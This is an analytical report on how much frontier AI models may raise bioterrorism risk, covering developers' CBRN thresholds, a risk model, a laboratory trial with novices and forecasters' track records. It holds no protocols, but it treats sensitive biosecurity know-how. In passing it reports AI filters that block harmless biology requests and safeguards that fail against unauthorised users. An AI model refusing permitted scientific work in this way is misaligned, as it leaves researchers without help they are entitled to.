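Experts interviewed for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, say researchers have produced many test results without first agreeing how much risk is tolerable, so officials have no way to decide how to act on them.

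### A fivefold gain

In the 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic held that a fivefold gain over the internet alone would mean significant added risk. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic considered that gain low enough to keep the risk acceptable, but too high to rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 capability threshold.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found the fivefold bar confusing. The internet-only group's plans scored 25%, so meeting the bar would have required a score of 125%. Epoch AI inferred that the scale must have run past 100%, since otherwise no model could have met the bar. It also couldn't tell where the figure of five came from.

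If the maximum score was 100%, Opus 4 raised the average to about 63%, halfway between the internet-only score and the maximum. Someone who looked only at the ratio would have thought the model was far from dangerous.

When success is rare, a fivefold gain is a much lower bar than a gain of ten percentage points. If 1% of novices can complete a laboratory task, the first raises that to 5% and the second to 11%. Choosing between such bars requires estimating how many people would try the task and what would happen if they succeeded.

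### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, makes such an estimate for one scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). In this scenario, one to five people, acting for no state or organisation, make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

He supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. The first is a three-month randomised trial of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), in which the system raises the share who can make a known virus by ten percentage points. In the second trial, it helps people with the same qualifications write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9. That was the "satisfactory" mark in RAND's 2024 study, where internet-only teams averaged about 3.5.

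For each of three groups, he multiplies the number of people by four probabilities: that a person could do the laboratory work, that someone who could do it would also overcome the practical obstacles, that such a person would try in a given year, and that the attempt would lead to an epidemic. He then adds the results. Arrows in the table mark the inputs he changes once AI has passed both tests.

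| Input | Biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He puts the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic at about 20% for every group, with or without AI. Without AI, he estimates that 52,000 STEM graduates are capable (20 million × 1% × 26%). At 0.03 attempts per million capable people each year, they have a 0.16% yearly chance of making an attempt and a 0.03% chance of causing an epidemic. With AI, he estimates that 572,000 graduates are capable and each is twice as likely to try, which raises their contribution to the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 0.7%.

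For all three groups together, Righetti's central estimate rises from 0.15% a year to about 1%. He asked six biosecurity experts and five forecasters with outstanding records to review his work and give their own estimates, and their medians rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the web page for the study, gives the reviewers' figures as Righetti's own conclusion, so readers may see both pairs of numbers attributed to him. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, so their figures are not a fully independent check.

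Righetti estimates the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions might die. At the value American agencies put on preventing a death, the harm comes to about $100 billion a year. He thinks this would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's policy, and that it "demands action, but not overreaction".

### Which assumptions carry the result

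A trial would measure only one of the changes in the table. Applying them one at a time to Righetti's central inputs shows how much depends on the others. (The totals differ slightly from his because he ran simulations over the whole range of each input.)

| Change, each added to the ones above | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
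| Graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 0.83% |
| Biologists' laboratory success doubles | 0.95% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises tenfold | 1.14% |

The trial result alone roughly triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's judgement about indirect effects, mainly that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. That seems plausible, but a trial with paid volunteers can't test it.

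The second test, on attack plans, does not change the table. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who master the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, so they would also handle the practical obstacles fairly well. Graduates who succeed only because of AI would be less able, but he assumes that its help with planning makes up the difference. If it didn't, and these graduates overcame the obstacles half as often, the increase in risk would be little more than half as large.

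His treatment of persistence also seems to overstate AI's effect. He estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who work for one month would continue for three. Participants in a three-month trial have wages and a schedule to keep them going. But he adds the trial's full gain of ten percentage points to every graduate's chance of success. Adding only a third of that gain would lower the final risk from 1.1% to about 0.7%. However, people who continued for a year might gain more than ten points.

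The number of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti compares the few known cases of people who sought biological weapons with more common kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. He estimates that between 0.003 and 0.3 per million STEM graduates would try each year, a hundredfold range. He suspects that governments have better data. He relies heavily on private conversations for the 20% chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic, and withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so readers can't check it.

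Because these uncertainties multiply, Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. The lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for choosing a threshold to the nearest percentage point. Righetti regards the result as a lower bound on total biological risk because it covers only one scenario and leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon.

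Righetti's laboratory bar has the advantage of being testable. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%, only slightly more than Active Site had in 2025. In that trial, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the share of participants who finished the core tasks ran from a drop of about 9 points to a gain of about 7, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of a ten-point gain on those tasks. But Active Site's participants did separate tasks over eight weeks, whereas Righetti has in mind one complete procedure over three months, and nobody has published such a trial with 2026 models.

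Righetti also considers a system that could help discover new viruses, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but that expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000 because the epidemics would be worse. A developer that measured only how many people a model could help would miss most of that increase.

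### What the developers have concluded

Developers have based their decisions on written tests, planning trials and expert judgement.

| Date | Model | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's models in general | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic cannot rule out CBRN-3 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High, as a precaution |
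| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably at CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, with less confidence than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |

The 2025 entries are precautions. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers ten kinds of test, from the planning trial to questions about images from virology laboratories. After these tests, Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out CBRN-3, which it had ruled out for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help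 a novice cause severe biological harm. It said the same about GPT-5 a month later.

A precaution of this kind shows when the developer stopped being sure that the model couldn't help. The ability itself might have appeared earlier, if the tests missed it, or much later. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025, within weeks of both companies' decisions. The trial included Opus 4 and found no clear benefit in the laboratory. That result doesn't contradict the decisions, because a company can be right to take precautions against an ability that its model turns out not to have.

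Anthropic's language became more definite in 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview tests, reports that the model probably crossed CB-1 because it could provide specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5 the same month. According to NTI, both companies judged that their models gave meaningful help to people with some technical background, but not the equivalent of expert help with new catastrophic weapons.

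When Anthropic launched the public version of Mythos 5 in June, it stated that such models "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", explaining that they could give information or advice that people couldn't have got from other sources. This is a stronger claim about an edge over the internet than Anthropic had made in 2025. But Anthropic described only a risk, and it has published no trial in which novices with one of these models did better in a laboratory.

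The conclusions apply to particular models and don't imply that every new system has the same edge. Also in June 2026, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

Anthropic has concluded that its models lack the ability CB-2 describes, but this conclusion has become less certain. Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. It also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2, but that model is not more capable overall than the public version of Mythos 5, so the decision added little evidence about the most capable systems.

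### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can read Anthropic's descriptions of its tests, but not the plans participants wrote or the questions experts asked. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside assessment that found Anthropic's conclusion probably right, identifies one automated test whose result may be too low. In that test, which involved designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model was limited to one million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget, which would make a negative finding less secure.

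They also complain that Anthropic has introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Automated tests matter more as models improve, because experts may take too long to judge a model before its release. A better check would let an outside group see the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who choose part of the company's board. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and that it must approve the reviewers. Each report covers all of the company's models together, so a review could still come too late for a particular release.

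The new policy also gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to an overall judgment of the risk. That is reasonable when a model already gets top scores on many tests. But outsiders can't check an overall judgment against a published threshold, as they can a test score.

### An edge that the public may not get

Developers usually test what a model can do without safeguards, so their conclusions don't describe what an ordinary user gets. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms, Mythos 5.1 and a public version, Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology. When someone asked the previous version, Fable 5, a question that its filters flagged as risky, the system sent the question to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the user got only that model's edge over the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of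 biology questions rerouted this way "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic admits that its filters are stricter than ideal and sometimes block harmless requests. Biologists NTI interviewed had the same complaint about safeguards in general. Biologists at some organisations can get more help. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, through a programme for trusted users, whose early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Trained biologists in large organisations may therefore get a substantive edge well before students or independent researchers do, even if the model could help all of them.

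Restrictions also fail. SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would hold up against people determined to defeat them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted partners because it could find security flaws in software, but within days there were reports that unauthorised people had used it.

Open-weight models run outside the developer's control, which limits how long any company can withhold an edge. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag held for biology, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared around August 2026. Righetti's figures assume no safeguards, so they would apply better to such a model than to a closed one.

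The lag in biology may be longer if developers filter the training data. Reflection AI's Beam, released in November 2026, scored 52% on its version of the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5.5 had the same score seven months earlier, but on a different set of questions, so seven months is only a rough estimate of the lag.

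## When do forecasters expect a substantive edge, and how have their forecasts fared?

Forecasters' dates for a substantive edge range from late 2025 into the 2030s. Those who made checkable predictions mostly expected progress to come later than it did on written tests and sooner than it has in laboratory work. In the latest survey, from April 2026, the median forecaster expects novices with AI to have only a small lead in the laboratory even in 2030.

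### Two to three years from 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave a US Senate subcommittee an early prediction with a timeframe. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months testing whether models could help with steps that people couldn't learn about from Google or textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate safeguards, they could "fill in all the missing pieces". Fox News's quotation from the hearing has "danger" instead of "risk" but gives the same timeframe.

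He started from three trends in AI training. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives a rough measure of the growth in models' power, from about 5.7-fold a year at the slow end of his ranges (2 × 1.4 × 2) to 20-fold at the fast end (5 × 2 × 2). A model would have about 32 times the power of a 2023 model after two years at the slow rate, or 8,000 times after three years at the fast rate. The testimony doesn't show how much either increase would improve a model's ability to help with biology, so that part of his forecast was a judgement.

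Amodei's deadline, counted from the hearing, fell between July 2025 and July 2026. On a generous reading, he was about right. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help to people with a basic technical background. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were approaching, or might already have reached, the knowledge needed for a complete project.

On a stricter reading, the plan would have to work. In the trial Anthropic published in April 2026, every protocol that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview had at least two errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic has published no comparable trial of a stronger model, so there is no public evidence that models supplied all the missing pieces by July 2026.

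The prediction would have been hard to prove wrong. Amodei gave no probability, and there can be a "substantial risk" of something that never happens. Anthropic also made the prediction, built the models and ran most of the tests that bear on it. The absence of an attack doesn't count against him, because he was predicting what models could do without safeguards. He has since written that he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

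### After 2030, or within months

The Forecasting Research Institute produced a more systematic forecast in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

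Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. Respondents then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which models had some new ability by early 2026. In the scenario where models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

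According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. For most of the other abilities, experts favoured dates between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then compared models with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, two to four months after respondents made their forecasts. The institute thinks models had probably also gained another of the abilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

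The risk estimates fit these late dates. The overall chance of an epidemic is at least the chance that models match the team times the chance of an epidemic if they do. A forecaster who gave both median answers must therefore have put the chance of a match by early 2026 at 20% or less (0.3 / 1.5).

Other answers are harder to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus, slightly below the 1.5% for a high score on a written test. Such a widespread practical ability ought to be more alarming than a test result. The medians are so close that their order may be noise, but experts clearly treated the test score as a sign of serious practical help. They also thought that strong model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together reduce the 1.25% risk to 0.4%.

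The superforecasters' median risk estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7% in the VCT scenario, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures. That is less than double, whereas experts expected the risk to rise fivefold. The institute nonetheless describes the two groups' results as similar.

### A timetable for experts and novices

The same post, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, gives median dates for four kinds of help. These cover experts and novices, each working on either known weapons or new ones that would take original research.

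| Whom AI can help | With known weapons | With new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Already by August 2025 | Late 2026 |
| Novices | Late 2025 | Early 2028 |

The forecaster relied heavily on developers' statements to estimate when AI would help novices with known weapons. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, and Anthropic couldn't rule out such help. The forecaster concluded that it was no more than a few months away. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, a model offers substantial help to terrorists at about the same time.

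This forecast was only slightly early in the judgement of Anthropic and OpenAI, which decided in April 2026 that their models probably gave such help. But no laboratory trial has shown that these models help novices do the work. Agreement with the developers is also a weak test of the forecaster's skill, because a forecast based on developers' warnings is likely to match what they announce next.

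For experts and new weapons, the forecaster used METR's measure of how long a software task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. If that length kept doubling every four months, as it had since 2024, it would pass eight hours by about April 2026. Models have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long, so reaching that success rate on eight-hour tasks would take two more doublings, until December 2026. The forecaster thought a model this reliable could probably support original research.

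The software part of this forecast has held up. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeds half the time on software tasks that take human experts about 12 hours. The biological part is much less certain, and the forecaster calls software tasks "at best very weak proxies" for dangerous ability in biology.

The forecaster predicted only that AI would support experts by the end of 2026, and whether the forecast proves correct may depend on wording. Anthropic still placed its models below CB-2 in September 2026, which suggests the forecast is wrong, but a model now has to replace world-leading specialists to reach that threshold. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers is closer to what the forecaster predicted.

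Crowd forecasts have the same difficulty. The post quotes one that gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce a model at AI Safety Level 3 before the end of 2025, although Anthropic had already released Opus 4 under that level's safeguards in May. Perhaps the forecasters were slow to update, or perhaps they thought safeguards applied as a precaution didn't count.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

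Active Site's laboratory trial allowed a cleaner test because forecasters made numerical predictions before they saw the results. Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Each predicted what share of novices would finish all three core tasks with AI and with the internet alone. The ratios and differences below come from the median predictions.

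| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates with and without AI, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

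The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from both success rates. Yet they expected the smallest relative gain from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core tasks, which pooled all the trial's data. So the virologists were too optimistic about beginners in general, but may have been nearly right about how much AI helps them. This ratio is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed, because it compares two medians.

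The ranking is also uncertain because each group had so few people. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between groups in their tests, but the groups kept the same order in more than three quarters of the samples they redrew from the data. They also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. Ten of the 15 best scorers were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

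### How the result changed their view of the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether an accident or an attack, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but only 26 of the 65 did. Thirty kept theirs the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 best scorers, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

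Forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a complete virus much more than their estimates of the risk. They evidently thought that other factors, such as accidents, trained attackers and people's motives, mattered more than what novices can do in eight weeks. The most accurate forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk, so different expectations about the trial can't explain most of the disagreement.

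A strong result in a future trial would change the forecasters' estimates more. If 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7%, a little over twice the starting estimate. If half the novices finished, the estimate would be 1.3%. Righetti expects a larger effect from a smaller gain. In the summary of his study, a gain of ten percentage points, together with help in planning, raises the yearly risk sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. He assumes that more people would try, and he counts only attacks by individuals and very small groups. The forecasters' total also includes accidents, whose likelihood would change little if novices were better equipped.

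The institute's two surveys are hard to reconcile. Experts in the earlier one said the risk would be 1.5% if models matched the top virologists on the VCT. Models had done so by the later survey, yet its median forecaster gave a baseline risk of 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts gave before considering any new ability. The later group included more superforecasters, who had reacted less to the VCT scenario, and some forecasters may have expected new safeguards to help.

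The earlier experts may also have raised their estimates because, in early 2025, a model that matched the top team within a year would have implied much faster AI progress than they expected. Once o3 had matched the team and little else had visibly changed, the test score looked less important. Either way, conditional estimates like these can be a poor guide to what people will believe when the condition is met.

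### What they expect from a repeat

Forecasters also predicted how often novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Parry and colleagues give no such forecasts for the internet-only group, so the best available comparison is that group's 2025 result, 6.6%.

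On that comparison, the 2026 forecast implies almost no edge. The 2030 forecast implies a success rate 1.7 times as high, a gain of about four percentage points. That is less than Righetti's ten points, the fivefold gain Anthropic once used for written plans, and the doubling or tripling Amodei calls "substantial uplift". A quarter of forecasters expected 15% or more in 2030. At 15%, the success rate would be more than double, but the gain would still be less than ten points. The edge would be smaller if the internet-only group also improved by 2030.

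A repeat of the trial at the same size would probably fail to detect the edge that the median forecaster expects. If the true rates were 6.6% and 11%, a trial with 75 people per group would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 650 people per group. Another result of "no significant difference" in 2030 from a trial of the original size would therefore not show that the edge had failed to grow.

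Forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of their answers between 6% and 7.5%. This agreement is little guide to how a trial would turn out, because in a group of 77, only a count of exactly five finishers falls in that range. Even if the true success rate were 7%, the chance of exactly five would be only about 18%. Forecasters had also seen one another's earlier answers, so some may have moved their own closer to the group's.

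These forecasts may be too low, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the advice on core task B. On the rough estimates above, perfect choices of materials and method would have raised the number of AI users who completed that task from 12 to between 18 and 25. If the number finishing all three tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from four to between six and eight, or 8% to 11% of the group. Correcting one kind of error could then produce most or all of the improvement that forecasters expect by 2030. The real gain might be smaller, because people who completed task B thanks to better advice could still fail the other tasks.

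### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The forecasters who expected AI to match virologists on the VCT only after 2030 mainly underestimated existing models. While they were answering, o1 already scored 35% on the test, and o3 reached 44% that April. They couldn't look up o1's score because SecureBio had not yet published the test. Someone who believed that models were far behind good virologists could reasonably expect them to take years to catch up, but the gap was only about nine points, and o3 closed it.

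Forecasters had no record to start from for the laboratory trial, because no trial of its size had measured what novices can do alone in a laboratory. Active Site had the same problem, and its planning assumptions were further from the results than the outside forecasts were. Novices without AI did worse overall than Active Site had expected, but better at cell culture.

Small errors about single tasks grow when forecasters combine the tasks. The forecast for the internet-only group was a 12% chance of finishing all three core tasks, and the actual figure was 6.6%. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, those figures would correspond to chances of about 49% and 40% on each task. An error of nine percentage points per task would therefore be enough to make the combined forecast almost twice the actual figure.

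Compounding explains much less of the error about AI users. On the same assumptions, the forecast of 27% implies a 65% chance of success on each task, while the actual 5.2% implies 37%. A gap that large suggests that forecasters misjudged how much the models would help novices. They could already read that o3 had outscored most virologists, which may have led them to expect too large a benefit for its users, because the score doesn't account for users' own mistakes.

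People also tend to overestimate what interventions will achieve. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, do this when predicting the results of social science experiments. Another possible reason for the virologists' high estimates for both groups is that people who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn.

If these explanations are right, forecasters underrated the models and overrated the people using them, and no single adjustment for optimism or pessimism about AI would fix both mistakes. Moving every date earlier because models did better on the VCT than forecasters expected would have made the forecasts about laboratory work even less accurate.

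### What each method of extrapolation assumes

All of these forecasts extend something that people can observe today to an ability that nobody has measured well.

| What the forecaster extends | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Growth in chips and training methods | General ability keeps rising with them, and help with biology rises with general ability |
| Scores on biology tests | Each extra point on the test gives users about as much extra help as before |
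| Length of software tasks | Progress in software carries over to biology, and some particular length marks the threshold |
| Judgements of experts and superforecasters | They know what today's models can do, and their errors mostly cancel out |
| Results of laboratory trials | A few past trials reveal the trend, and later trials use similar people and tasks |

Growth in chips is fairly easy to project, but it is the least direct indicator of how much AI would help a person in a laboratory. Amodei's ranges allow a 250-fold difference in how powerful models would be by his deadline, and a developer can remove hazardous biology from the training data however many chips it has.

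Test scores are more relevant to this question, but extrapolating them predicts future scores rather than when novices will succeed. Since o3, the best VCT score has risen by about 0.7 points a month. At that pace, it would rise from 56% in September 2026 to 75% at the end of 2028. Nobody knows how much a model scoring 75% would help a novice, because the only large laboratory trial used models that scored around 44%.

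Forecasts based on the length of software tasks that AI can complete depend heavily on how quickly that length doubles. From GPT-5's level, a model needs almost four doublings to succeed on eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. That would take until late 2026 if each doubling takes four months, or late 2027 if each takes seven. Requiring 16-hour tasks would add one more doubling.

Surveys can average out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that nearly everyone shares. In early 2025 few respondents could have known how well models did on an unpublished test, so asking ten times as many people would probably have produced much the same date. Surveys work better when respondents can see recent results, but their forecasts then depend heavily on those results. The median forecast of 7% for 2026 is close to the 5.2% and 6.6% the forecasters had just read about.

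Laboratory trials measure what matters, but one trial can't show a trend. Forecasts for repeat trials suggest a rough one, with the success rate of novices using AI rising from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030. That rate would reach 16.6%, ten points above the 2025 internet-only group, in about 2036 if it kept growing by one point a year, or around 2034 if it kept growing by the same percentage each year. Both dates assume steady progress, but success can also climb suddenly, as in the five-step example. If the work consisted of three independent tasks with equal chances of success, raising the chance on each from 40% to 55% would produce the whole ten-point gain.
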